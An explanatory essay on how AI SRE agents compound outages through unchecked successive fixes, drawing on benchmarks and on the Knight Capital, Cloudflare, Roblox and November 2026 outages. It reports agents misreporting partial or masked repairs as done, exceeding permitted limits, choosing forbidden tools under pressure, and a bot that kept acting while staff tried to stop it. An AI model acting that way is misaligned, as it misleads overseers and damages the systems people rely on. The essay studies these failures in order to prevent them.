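# How AI agents make failures worse by applying one unchecked fix after another

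## How a plausible repair can deepen a failure

Error compounding happens when one wrong fix to a failing computer system makes later fixes more likely to be wrong, or more harmful. It can happen to anyone who repairs a system while customers are using it. It now matters for AI because AI agents can do such repairs themselves. An agent is an AI model that repeatedly chooses an action, executes it with a tool such as a command line, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping live software services running, and an agent that does this work is an SRE agent.

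The engineer Boris Tane wants agents to respond first to every alert and to call a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases, but predicts complex failures in which the agents attempt a repair instead of calling anyone and make things worse. People would then arrive late and have to untangle both the original fault and the repairs.

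### A small service and its vocabulary

In this example, a small ticket shop has two web servers and one database, which accepts at most 100 connections from them at a time. At 14:00 the team installs a new release with a bug that makes some searches open a connection and never close it. By 14:40 these leaked connections have used up all 100 places, pages time out and an alert goes off.

The shop now has an incident, a period in which a live system is failing or degraded and someone is trying to restore it. A fix is any action meant to end or reduce the failure, whether or not it works. Diagnosis means identifying which component is at fault and what is wrong with it. Here, the new release is at fault because it leaves connections open. Mitigation means restoring service, with or without finding the cause. A common mitigation is rollback, which returns a component to an earlier recorded state.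 The shop would do this by reinstalling Monday's release.

Engineers normally act before a diagnosis is complete, and they are often right to. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter on SRE practice, advises them to get the system working as well as it can before looking for the cause. An essay that O'Reilly published with Google recommends keeping emergency measures ready that work even when nobody fully understands the outage. But an example in the same essay shows the limits of this approach. An engineer moves traffic away from one server because a recent release is causing errors there, then sees the same errors 30 minutes later when the next server gets the release. Engineers need to diagnose at least enough to know what kind of failure they have before they act.

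An agent knows about the shop only through its tools. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and IT operations, describes the work as a loop of state, observation and action. The system has a true state that nobody sees directly. The agent gets an observation that depends on that state, then takes an action, and the next state depends on both the old state and the action. Every fix therefore changes the system the agent is trying to observe, so an agent that acts again without looking again is relying on an outdated observation.

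An independent check tests the system's real state without relying on the agent's account of it. For example, the shop could run a script on an outside machine that buys a test ticket every minute, and could get its count of open connections directly from the database. The US Department of Energy (DOE, 1993) explains the need for independence in a standard on checking the work of plant operators. A verifier who watches an operator read the procedure, check the label, turn the valve and tick the box will naturally assume that all went well, although the operator may have misread the label. A verifier who comes later and inspects the valve alone will probably catch the mistake. A fix is unverified if another action follows it before anyone has established what the fix did.

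### Four ways a fix makes the next one worse

Suppose the shop's agent sees slow pages, assumes heavy traffic is the cause and adds four web servers. Each new server opens more connections to the database, which was already refusing some requests and now refuses nearly all of them. *ARBITER* (2026) reports a similar mistake in a test on Kubernetes, software for running services across many machines. In five runs, a bad release wasted processor time and needed to be rolled back. Each time, the standard autoscaler, which follows a fixed rule and is not an AI, responded to the high processor load by scaling to its configured maximum instead.

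A standard remedy can do damage in the wrong situation. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a restart that corrupts work in progress, and a rollback of a healthy server that cuts capacity just as demand rises. It also compares restarting a database with clearing a cache, a store of temporary copies. Both might have a 70% chance of success, but the restart could harm far more services and data and is far harder to reverse. The chance of success doesn't measure the damage from a failed attempt, which can be severe. In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026), an automatic repair system for failing AI training runs improved 46% of cases, yet the median case ended about 6% more severe than before. In one family of faults, it improved 40% of cases, but the median worsened by 63%.

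A fix can also destroy or change the evidence. If the agent restarts the shop's web servers, it erases the record in their memory of which searches were holding which connections. In its chapter, Google advises engineers to save logs even while they rush to restore service. Investigating can also obscure the evidence. If an engineer turns on detailed logging to investigate slow responses and the logging slows the system further, nobody can tell whether the added delay comes from the original fault or from the logging. Undocumented changes accumulate into what Google calls an "unknown hodge-podge configuration", which makes diagnosis harder because the list of recent changes is one of the best places to start. At 14:40 on Tuesday the shop's list has one suspicious entry, but after an hour of unverified fixes it might have nine, most of them the agent's own.

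The restart also closes the leaked connections, so pages load quickly and the alert clears. The bug is still there, and 40 minutes later the connections run out again. The restart is a good temporary mitigation, but it becomes a problem when the agent assumes the bug is fixed and closes the incident. Good alerting practice makes this mistake easier. In *Incident Management Guide*, Crume, Cepoi and colleagues advise teams to set alerts on what users experience and not on the internal workings of the system, so a fix that removes the symptom also silences the alert.

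In tests, agents often make repairs that only hide a fault's symptoms. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) ran 3,000 trials in which agents from five companies had an hour to repair faults in working copies of real applications. After the agent finished, the graders kept traffic running and either restarted the affected service or repeated the fault's trigger. In 782 of the 1,948 failed trials, the repair was working when the agent declared the job done but failed during these checks. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of agents that clean up after break-ins, found that the models' written plans usually proposed the most obvious fix and rarely recommended checking whether it had worked or whether normal services were still running afterwards.

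Finally, a plausible repair can leave the agent with a false belief about the system. After the restart appears to work, the shop's agent records that the servers were short of memory. When the pages slow down again, it gives the servers more memory, then schedules a restart every half hour, then raises the database's connection limit because the restarts seem to cause bursts of new connections. Each step follows sensibly from the one before, but all of them assume a memory shortage that does not exist. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), which tests agents by falsely telling them that their correct work is wrong, uses the category "cascading remediation" for cases where the first correction becomes the basis for further damage. In one of its tasks, the damaging path is to delete a valid reminder and then publish a false cancellation notice.

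An agent can also form false beliefs after a correct diagnosis. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested models and other methods on 302 incidents in a demonstration web shop. Even when the methods correctly identified both the faulty service and the type of fault, they chose an invalid repair in 39.5% to 62.0% of cases, depending on the method. A typical mistake was to restart a service when the fault lay in DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. An agent that does this will see no improvement, and it may well abandon the correct DNS diagnosis and continue restarting services.

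### An illustrative model

The risk of harm builds up quickly over repeated attempts at a fix. In an invented example, each attempt independently has a 0.3 probability of curing the failure, a 0.5 probability of doing nothing and a 0.2 probability of doing harm. The chance of harm is in a realistic range, though the only close measurement counts useless actions together with harmful ones. Dai and colleagues found that 21.4% of actions by an ungated language model either failed or worsened the incident. The same model resolved 72.4% of incidents, so a cure rate of 0.3 describes an incident that is harder than average.

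If an agent makes five attempts and never notices when one of them has fixed the failure, it avoids harm only if all five are harmless. With an 80% chance that each attempt is harmless, the probability of that is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The chance of at least one harmful attempt is therefore about 67%.

A second agent checks after every attempt and stops at the first cure. The first attempt that has any effect is harmful with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. The chance that at least one of five attempts has an effect is 1 - 0.5^5, or 0.97. The probability of harm before any cure is therefore 0.4 x 0.97 = 39%. The gap between the two agents, 28 percentage points, consists of runs in which the first agent repaired the system without damaging it, then kept making changes and broke it.

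Real agents do this. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu and colleagues identified 1,638 trials in which the agent had carried out every action of the reference solution, and only 59% of those passed. The pass rate was 70% when the agent made no further changes and 53% when it made more. This gap may overstate the benefit of stopping, since agents probably keep changing things when the system still looks unhealthy. But 329 of the trials failed a safety check, mostly because the agent had undone its own successful repair. In 38 cases, the agent had repaired the connection pool and then raised its size above the permitted limit, much as in the ticket shop example.

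About as many trials, 340, failed for the opposite reason. The agent made the right repair but stopped before the system had recovered, while a backlog was still draining or damage from the original fault still needed clearing. Stopping at the first cure is therefore harder than it looks in the model, and requires a long enough check under real traffic. *AIR* (2026) proposes a short delay between steps, so that problems caused by one action can appear before the agent takes the next. Time pressure, as at Knight Capital in 2012 and Cloudflare in 2025, leaves no room for this delay.

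Undoing harmful steps lowers the risk further. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes a test system that records the state before each risky change, watches for a few seconds, reverses the change if service gets worse, and tells the agent why before its next decision. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) reports successful rollbacks in 55% of cases for an unguarded model and 90% with checks beforehand. If the agent in our model notices every harmful step and tries to reverse it, the chance of lasting harm before a cure falls from 39% to 21% at the 55% rate and to 5% at the 90% rate. If it notices only half of the harmful steps, the risk is still 25% even at the 90% rate.

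Rollback mostly repairs damage to the system. It does not restore the lost record of connections or correct the agent's theory about memory. It has also had little testing. None of the 13 operational systems that Bilal and colleagues examined in detail demonstrated an independently assessed rollback mechanism.

### Attempts that depend on each other

Assuming that attempts are independent usually overstates the agent's chances. Five attempts by one agent in one incident tend to share a diagnosis, and if it is wrong, all five target the wrong problem. Suppose the agent starts with the right diagnosis half the time. With the right diagnosis, each attempt cures with probability 0.6, does nothing with probability 0.3 and harms with probability 0.1. With the wrong one, an attempt never cures, does nothing with probability 0.7 and harms with probability 0.3. On average, the first attempt has the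 same odds as before, 0.3 for a cure, 0.5 for no effect and 0.2 for harm. The outcome over five attempts depends on whether the agent can change its diagnosis.

| An agent that stops at the first cure | Cured within five attempts | Harm before any cure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 83% | 39% |
| Keeps its first diagnosis throughout | 49% | 49% |
| Corrects a wrong diagnosis after one failed attempt | 98% | 27% |

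For the agent that never notices a cure, keeping one diagnosis slightly lowers the chance of any harm, from 67% to 62%. The average number of harmful steps stays at one per run, but they are concentrated in the runs where the diagnosis is wrong. The adjusted model is still too optimistic in one respect, because it leaves out that harm in the shop would worsen the odds of later attempts.

In the last row of the table, the assumption of independence is too pessimistic, because an agent can learn from a failed attempt. Google values negative results for this reason, and recommends tests with mutually exclusive outcomes, so that any result rules something out. If the shop's agent adds one server and sees the database refuse more requests, it has good evidence against the traffic theory. It gets that evidence only if it checks the result and changes nothing else in the meantime, a discipline that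 the Roblox outage of 2021 illustrates.

When two faults are present, even a careful agent may discard a correct diagnosis, because repairing one fault may change nothing visible. An agent may also mistake a partial repair for a complete one. In the *Incident-Arena* tasks with several faults, agents carried out only part of the solution in 595 trials. They declared 549 of these complete, and 15 passed.

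### A bad sequence and a single catastrophic action

An agent can cause a disaster with a single action, without compounding earlier mistakes. Suppose the shop's agent decides that the database disk is too full and deletes a storage volume that holds both the orders and their backups. The deletion would have done just as much damage if every earlier step had been correct.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of agent failures, separates "accumulating actions" from "destroyed recovery paths". The first category includes the case of an Australian telecommunications firm whose incident-management bot kept sending out field technicians in error while staff were trying to stop it. No single dispatch was catastrophic, but the total cost was substantial, and stopping the bot did not recall the technicians already on the road. The second category covers agents that remove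 the means of restoring what they have changed.

A bad sequence of fixes leaves room to intervene between steps. Rollback and checks after each fix help, as do the mechanical stop rules that Bilal and colleagues recommend, such as a limit on the number of actions or a halt when observations keep contradicting each other. The bot also shows that people need a way to stop an agent immediately.

All of these come too late to prevent an irreversible action. If one attempt in a hundred is irreversible, five attempts carry a 4.9% risk of at least one irreversible action. Stopping at the first cure reduces that risk to 2.7%, but only because the agent makes fewer attempts; checking an action afterwards does not lower its risk. The protection has to be in place before the action, through permissions that exclude deletion, backups that the agent cannot reach, or a second party who examines the intended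 step. DOE generally prefers that the verifier check later and alone, but it makes an exception where a mistake could shut down critical equipment. In that case, the operator and the verifier each identify the component independently and agree on the action before anyone touches it.

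## Hurried repairs at Knight Capital in 2012 and Cloudflare in 2025

Checking a fix takes time, whether a colleague reviews it beforehand or an engineer inspects the result afterwards. During an outage that time costs money, so people are tempted to skip the check. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in one morning in 2012, and its engineers made the failure worse while trying to stop it. Cloudflare, which filters and carries traffic for websites, had an outage of about 25 minutes in December 2025 after its staff sent a small change to every server at once.

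### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the Knight failure, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to Power Peg, a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg was part of SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller orders and sent those to the market. Power Peg used a counter to track when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. If the function were switched on again, it would keep sending orders to the market after the customer's order was complete.

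In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on 1 August. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had previously switched on Power Peg. Technicians began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written rule requiring a review.

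At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began sending staff emails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The systems sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody used them later to diagnose the problem.

When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held unmatched trades. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. Trades reached the account from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the large positions came from, and the monitoring tool fell behind under the load.

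Knight's engineers tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. In one attempt, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. This was in effect a rollback, an understandable choice because the trouble had appeared just after Knight introduced the code. But the new code was working correctly, and once it was gone, the flagged orders that kept arriving activated Power Peg on those seven servers too.

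Knight stopped the orders at about 10:15, after roughly 45 minutes. SMARS had sent millions of orders into the market while processing 212 customer orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold, in the other 74, about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its loss averaged about $10 million a minute during the failure. In 2013 it agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

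The SEC found that the uninstall worsened the problem, but did not report what time it happened or how many orders followed. Since those details are missing, nobody can tell how the failure would have gone without the repair, or how much of the loss came from the uninstall. The original fault was already expensive, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole $460 million to the repair.

Knight had better options than doing nothing. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the losses whatever their cause, and the SEC faulted Knight for giving its engineers no clear guidance on when to do that. A quick comparison of the software on the eight servers would probably have shown which one was different. If the engineers still suspected the new code, they could have removed it from one server and watched that server's orders before removing it from the other six.

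### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Cloudflare's outage began while its engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. The flaw let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. According to TechInformed, the React team had rated it 10.0, the highest possible severity, earlier that week.

Cloudflare (2025) published its account the same day. Its firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of each incoming request in memory for inspection. To cover more React sites, staff began raising this limit to 1 megabyte, using a system that introduces changes gradually. During the rollout they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off using a different system, which sends changes to the entire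 network within seconds.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | Staff deploy the change that turns off the testing tool, and errors begin |
| 08:48 | The change reaches the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automated alerts go off and Cloudflare declares an incident |
| 09:11 | Staff reverse the change |
| 09:12 | The reversal reaches the whole network and all traffic recovers |

The customers affected accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served. Almost every request to their sites returned an error.

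Staff had turned off the tool with a killswitch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a misbehaving firewall rule. They followed the written procedure and had used the killswitch several times before, but nobody had ever applied it to a rule that runs another set of rules, as this one did. The software correctly skipped the rule, then failed when it tried to read the results the rule would have produced. The bug had gone unnoticed for years. A trial on a few of the older servers that contained it would very likely have revealed it, because the failure there was immediate and nearly total.

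Cloudflare already had reason to distrust the fast channel, because another security-related change had spread across its network on 18 November, less than three weeks earlier, and caused an outage. Cloudflare (2025) put the length of that outage at about two hours and ten minutes. The company had planned gradual rollouts and health checks for such configuration changes but had not finished them. After the December outage, it halted all changes to its network until better protection was in place.

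Cloudflare recovered by reversing its latest change, which is roughly what Knight tried to do. Cloudflare had stronger evidence that this change was the cause, because errors began within a minute of it. Knight had installed its new code over several days, and the servers that had it were working. Cloudflare is also a milder case of error compounding, since its published timeline contains one harmful step and one successful reversal. Even so, its team added a risky change while an earlier, careful one was still in progress.

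### What time pressure does to checking

Skipping a check usually saves time and does no harm. If one fix in ten is harmful, this is true nine times out of ten. Engineers who learn from those nine cases will come to see the check as a formality, and an outage gives them a good reason to skip it.

Hurry also makes diagnosis worse. In a 1983 handbook on human error in nuclear power plants, Swain and Guttmann gave central estimates of the chance that a control-room team would fail to diagnose an abnormal event in the time available. The chance was 1 in 10 after ten minutes, 1 in 100 after twenty and 1 in 1,000 after thirty. In HEART, a method for estimating human error that J. C. Williams published in 1986, a shortage of time to detect and correct mistakes can multiply the chance of an error by up to 11. Only unfamiliarity with the situation has a higher multiplier, 17, and people handling a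 rare outage often face both. These figures rest heavily on expert judgement, and running a website differs from running a reactor, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

AI agents don't get tired or frightened, but they can still be put under time pressure by an instruction in the prompt, a limit on running time or a growing queue of failures (as in SRE-Marathon, a test of repairing many failures under pressure). *PropensityBench* (2025) offers some evidence that such pressure changes how agents behave. In its simulated tasks, agents could use a permitted tool or a forbidden one that made the task easier, and the pressure on them increased in steps. On average, models chose the forbidden tool in about 19% of cases without pressure and about 47% with it. This is indirect evidence about agents that repair live systems, because deadlines were only one of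 several kinds of pressure and the benchmark measured rule-breaking rather than skipped checks.

Agents have the advantage of speed. Comparing the software on eight servers might take a person ten minutes and a script a few seconds, so an agent has time for checks that a person in a hurry does not. But the same speed makes an unchecked agent more dangerous, because one that acts every 30 seconds could apply 50 fixes during Cloudflare's 25-minute outage.

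### When a check is worth the delay

A check pays for itself when the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than the cost of waiting for it:

(chance the fix is harmful) × (chance the check catches it) × (extra loss if it goes ahead) > (outage cost per minute) × (minutes the check takes)

Suppose a fix has a 10% chance of being harmful and a check would catch 80% of harmful fixes. A harmful fix adds $600,000 to the losses, and the outage costs $10,000 a minute. The check then prevents an average loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × $600,000 = $48,000, which is the cost of 4.8 minutes of outage. Any check shorter than that saves money on average.

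A high cost per minute is not a reason to skip the check if a bad fix would prolong the outage, because the extra minutes would be just as expensive. At $10,000 a minute, a bad fix that adds an hour does $600,000 of damage, and the limit on checking is 4.8 minutes. At $50,000 a minute, the same hour does $3 million of damage, but the limit is still 4.8 minutes, because the cost per minute cancels out and leaves 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 minutes. The limit would fall if the damage stayed at $600,000, since $48,000 covers only 58 seconds at the higher rate, but often the damage won't stay the same.

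The estimates for the fix and the check matter more. At a 20% chance of harm, as in the illustrative model of repeated fixes, the limit doubles to 9.6 minutes. If instead a rushed engineer catches only 40% of harmful fixes, the limit falls to 2.4 minutes. Time pressure can therefore make a check both more necessary and less effective, which favours automatic checks that a team prepares before the outage.

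The rule doesn't include the cost of wrongly rejecting good fixes. Suppose the check rejects 5% of good fixes, and each mistake adds ten minutes, at a cost of $100,000. The expected cost is 0.9 × 0.05 × $100,000 = $4,500, which lowers the limit from 4.8 minutes to 4.35. The correction is small here, but a check that often rejects good fixes could cost more than it saves.

At Knight, losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so with the same probabilities the rule would justify a one-minute check only if the bad fix would add roughly $128 million in losses. Engineers in that position should first disconnect the system to stop the losses. After that, each minute costs the firm only missed business, and they have time to check properly.

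At Cloudflare, nothing was down when staff turned off the testing tool. A slower rollout would only have delayed protecting customers from the React flaw. That delay could have harmed customers, but the extent was hard to estimate because it depended on how soon attackers would strike and how many sites the larger memory limit would protect. The faster rollout risked a failure across the whole network, and even a small probability of that would have justified a few minutes' trial on a few servers.

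The rule also treats every dollar of loss as equally bad, which is reasonable for losses that an organisation can absorb. Knight's loss left it short of the capital that brokers must hold. A firm that could fail after one bad fix should spend longer checking a fix than the rule suggests.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, the harm done by leaving security flaws open became a subject of national debate in the United States. Within a week, failures hit Microsoft 365, air traffic, several large banks, United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence. Many officials and executives blamed the failures on AI finding software flaws so quickly that organisations were installing patches for them without enough testing. The evidence for this explanation varies considerably between outages.

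The NSA blamed "scheduled routine maintenance" for the failure of its internal classified network, according to *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* (Toropin and Tucker, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said more specifically that some systems had not come back up as expected after patching. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) connects the patching to PHP, a common programming language. *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* (CBS News) cites multiple sources for the same cause. The disruption lasted three days. On the second day, it was still unknown whether AI had found the flaw in PHP, according to *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026).

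For the banks, the public evidence is second-hand. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, that botched patches were linked to both the NSA and the banking outages. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) quotes a *Washington Sun* report, based on three sources, that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing and said the patches were meant to fix flaws that AI had identified. An unnamed congressional official, quoted by Tangermann (2026) in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, described organisations pushing through many patches at once, "more than the system was designed for". If that is right, the banks would also have found it hard to tell which patch had caused the trouble. But *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages,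 experts say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, still described the causes as unclear and rushed patching as only a likely major factor.

Two of the largest failures have other explanations. Microsoft (2026) traced its outage of 12 November to a hidden defect in Windows that appeared when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from its Teams service had moved to the affected servers, and North American use was at its peak. Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026) traces the defect to a July update. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) describes that update as a fix for the servers, which ran for more than three months without visible harm and then contributed to an outage of nearly 24 hours. A five-minute check after installation would not have caught the defect, but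 a test under heavy load with some servers missing might have.

*Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) cites *New York Times* reporting that the halt to air traffic came from a newly installed router at a small radar facility in Arkansas. Nobody had yet established whether the cause was a faulty router, tampering or human error. Apple said its outage followed an internal update, but that does not show that the update was a security patch.

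Officials also disagreed about how far the outages were connected. Starks (2026) reports in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* that Trump administration witnesses repeatedly cited patching at a hearing on 18 November but did not say that AI had found the flaws. Clayton called the incidents unrelated, while Representative James Walkinshaw said they were no coincidence because everyone was "frantically patching systems". The witnesses agreed there was no evidence of a cyberattack.

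The rush to patch is well documented. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security firm Qualys reported in The Straits Times. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said fear of hackers was forcing the company to release fixes "instantaneously", without the careful testing of the past. In these accounts, AI finds the flaws and people install the patches. Forlini points out that it is unclear what information the people who approved those patches got from the AI tools, or whether the tools overstated the danger. The outages are therefore evidence about hurried repairs in general, not about agents that apply one fix after another.

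Patching quickly may still be the right choice. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, but he compared the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. The decision rule suggests treating flaws differently depending on how likely an attack is. The security firm VulnCheck counted about 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 and knew of real attacks using 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. For those, each hour of delay can do serious harm. For most of the rest, a day of testing probably adds little risk, although attackers also have AI tools and can exploit a newly published flaw before the testing is finished.

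## Changing one thing at a time, and the Roblox outage of 2021

Engineers can avoid the confusion of installing many patches at once by making one change, observing its effect, and only then deciding on the next. The game platform Roblox worked roughly this way during a 73-hour outage in October 2021, but still made four wrong diagnoses before it found a cause.

### Four wrong diagnoses at Roblox

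About 50 million people used Roblox every day. Its services found each other through Consul, a directory that ran on a cluster of ten machines. One machine was the leader and copied every update to the others, normally in under 300 milliseconds. According to Roblox (2022), engineers began to investigate a slowdown at 13:37 Pacific time on 28 October and found that a typical update now took 2 seconds. By 16:35 the number of players online had halved, and a complete outage followed. Staff from HashiCorp, which makes Consul, joined the repair.

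| Hypothesis | Action | Result | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Consul machine has slow hardware (28 October, afternoon) | Replace one machine | Updates stay slow | One bad machine is probably not the cause |
| Traffic has outgrown the machines (28 October, evening) | Move most of the cluster to machines with twice the processor cores and faster disks | Updates still take about 2 seconds | More computing power does not help |
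| Consul's stored state has gone bad (29 October, 02:00) | Shut Consul down, restore a copy from the start of the outage, block access, then lift the block | Healthy at first, back to 2 seconds by 04:00 | Load from Roblox's own services triggers the failure, even without players |
| Thousands of reconnecting services overwhelm Consul (29 October, 04:00) | Cut all non-essential use, then bring it back gradually from 16:00 | Healthy at first, failing again by 02:00 on 30 October | The amount of load is not the whole explanation |
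| The larger machines make things worse (30 October, morning) | Go back to machines with the original number of cores | No improvement | Machine size alone does not explain the failure |
| Streaming, a new Consul feature, blocks updates (30 October, afternoon) | Turn streaming off everywhere | Updates take 300 milliseconds again at 15:51 | Streaming is one of two causes |

Roblox counts four failed diagnoses because it treats the restored copy as a recovery attempt.

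Roblox had adopted streaming to reduce the work of distributing updates, and had extended it to more services over several months. At 14:00 on 27 October, staff turned it on for the service that routes traffic. In the same rollout, they increased the number of machines running that service by 50%. Everything ran well for almost a day, so streaming was not an obvious suspect. But when services read and wrote heavily at the same time, streaming made updates queue for a single shared channel. The queueing was more severe on the larger machines, so the second repair may have made the failure worse.

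Even with streaming off, some machines were slow whenever they became leader. The team worked around this by preventing them from staying leader, and HashiCorp found the reason days later. Consul kept its log in BoltDB, a storage library that keeps a list of free pages and never returns their disk space. One log file of 4.2 gigabytes held only 489 megabytes of data. Its list of free pages had grown to 7.8 megabytes, and BoltDB rewrote the whole list every time Consul added an entry, even though the entry itself was 16 kilobytes or less.

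The restored copy of Consul's state probably also left incorrect scheduling data for the caches, one of several problems that kept engineers busy through the following night. On 31 October they let players back in, roughly 10% at a time, and checked database load, cache performance and overall stability at each step. Everyone had access by 16:45.

The engineers rightly reconsidered the cause after each failure, but they still took 50 hours from the first alarm to turn off streaming. Changing one thing at a time makes the result of each test more reliable, but it doesn't determine which test to run first. A review of recent changes would have identified streaming as a possible cause early, although it had run for a day without problems, which made it seem less likely. The team also lost important monitoring systems, which depended on Consul and failed with it.

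### The procedure and its sources

As a procedure for a live system, single-change discipline has seven steps:

1. Record the current state, including every setting that the change will touch.
2. Name the hypothesis.
3. Predict what should change if the hypothesis is right, and how soon.
4. Make one change.
5. Wait for the system to settle.
6. Compare the result with the prediction.
7. Keep the change or revert it, and write down which.

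In the ticket shop, whose new release leaks database connections, an engineer could reinstall Monday's release on one of the two web servers. If the new release is at fault, that server's count of open connections should stop climbing within a few minutes while the other server's count keeps rising. The engineer can then compare the two releases at the same time and under the same traffic.

The rule about single changes comes from software debugging. The University of Washington's *Debugging* (2014), a lecture on David Agans's book of the same name, lists "Change One Thing at a Time" among his nine rules. It describes a very bad strategy in which someone suspects X, Y or Z, changes all three and runs the program again. Agans also tells readers to keep a written trail and to confirm that removing the supposed cause removes the effect. O'Reilly's *Put It in Action*, a checklist from Paul Butcher's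 book *Debug It!*, includes advice similar to the prediction step, which is to understand what you will learn from an experiment.

Google's troubleshooting chapter applies the same experimental approach to live services, where engineers may "treat" a system by changing it in a controlled way and observing the result. For teams, Google's *Managing Incidents* adds that only the operations team should modify the system, while someone else tracks how far it has moved from normal. In the chapter's invented example, a well-meaning colleague deploys his own change without telling the engineer in charge, and the remaining servers restart and fail. Several agents working on one incident would need the same rule, because even if each made one change at a time, its changes could spoil the others' tests.

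One change can involve many settings if they all test the same hypothesis. When Roblox tested whether the volume of reconnections was the problem, it cut some services from hundreds of copies to single digits and had them report their health every 10 minutes instead of every 60 seconds. Either measure alone might have been too weak to test the idea.

It is hard to know how long to wait. Roblox's second restart looked healthy at first but had failed ten hours later. A much shorter recovery can mislead an agent. Fu and colleagues built a variant of one *Incident-Arena* task in which an outside process restored the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault resolved after a test write happened to succeed before the fault returned.

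While waiting, agents must also leave the system alone. In the *Incident-Arena* runs where agents applied every correct action, those that declared the job done within two minutes passed 72% of the time, while those that took ten minutes or more passed 19% of the time. Task difficulty doesn't seem to explain this, since quick finishers also did better within eleven of the twelve tasks where Fu and colleagues could compare them with slower ones. A more likely explanation is that many slow agents kept making changes.

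### Why overlapping changes hide their effects

Suppose an engineer makes changes A and B together. Let *a* and *b* be their separate effects on the error rate, and *i* any extra effect that appears only when both are in place. The engineer observes one number:

observed effect = *a* + *b* + *i*

If the error rate stays the same, perhaps neither change mattered. Or perhaps A removed 30 percentage points of errors and B added 30, in which case the engineer should keep A and remove B. The engineer can't tell which happened from the total alone. Three overlapping changes have eight combinations of settings, and the engineer has seen only two, the one before any of the changes and the one after all three.

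Roblox's move to larger machines may be a case of this. The new machines had more cores, which worsened the queueing for the shared channel, and faster disks, which could have helped with BoltDB's oversized writes. The team saw no overall improvement, and couldn't tell from that whether the disks had helped.

A single change can still mislead if something else shifts at the same time. Traffic often falls in the evening, for example, so a failing service may recover regardless of what the engineer did at 18:00. *One change at a time* (Needham, 2009) quotes Butcher's remedy, which is to undo whatever seems to have caused the improvement and verify that the old behaviour returns. On a live service this means breaking it again on purpose, so it makes more sense to try this on one server, or on a copy of the system after the incident.

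### Two faults that each break the service

The rule can fail badly when a system has two faults at once. Suppose the ticket shop's release leaks connections and its payment certificate has also expired, and either fault alone is enough to stop all sales.

| Old release reinstalled | Certificate renewed | Customers can buy tickets |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
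| Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent reinstalls the old release, sees no sales and puts the new release back. It then renews the certificate, still sees no sales and restores the expired one. Both repairs were correct, but an agent that reverts every fix without visible benefit will never reach the last row, where both are in place. STRATUS, which automatically undoes failed repairs, therefore needs a careful definition of failure.

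Part of the answer is to make a prediction that tests the leak theory directly, such as "The count of open connections will stop climbing." "Sales will resume" is a poor test because sales depend on many other things. The prediction about connections comes true even while the certificate is still expired, which gives the agent a reason to keep the old release and look for a second fault.

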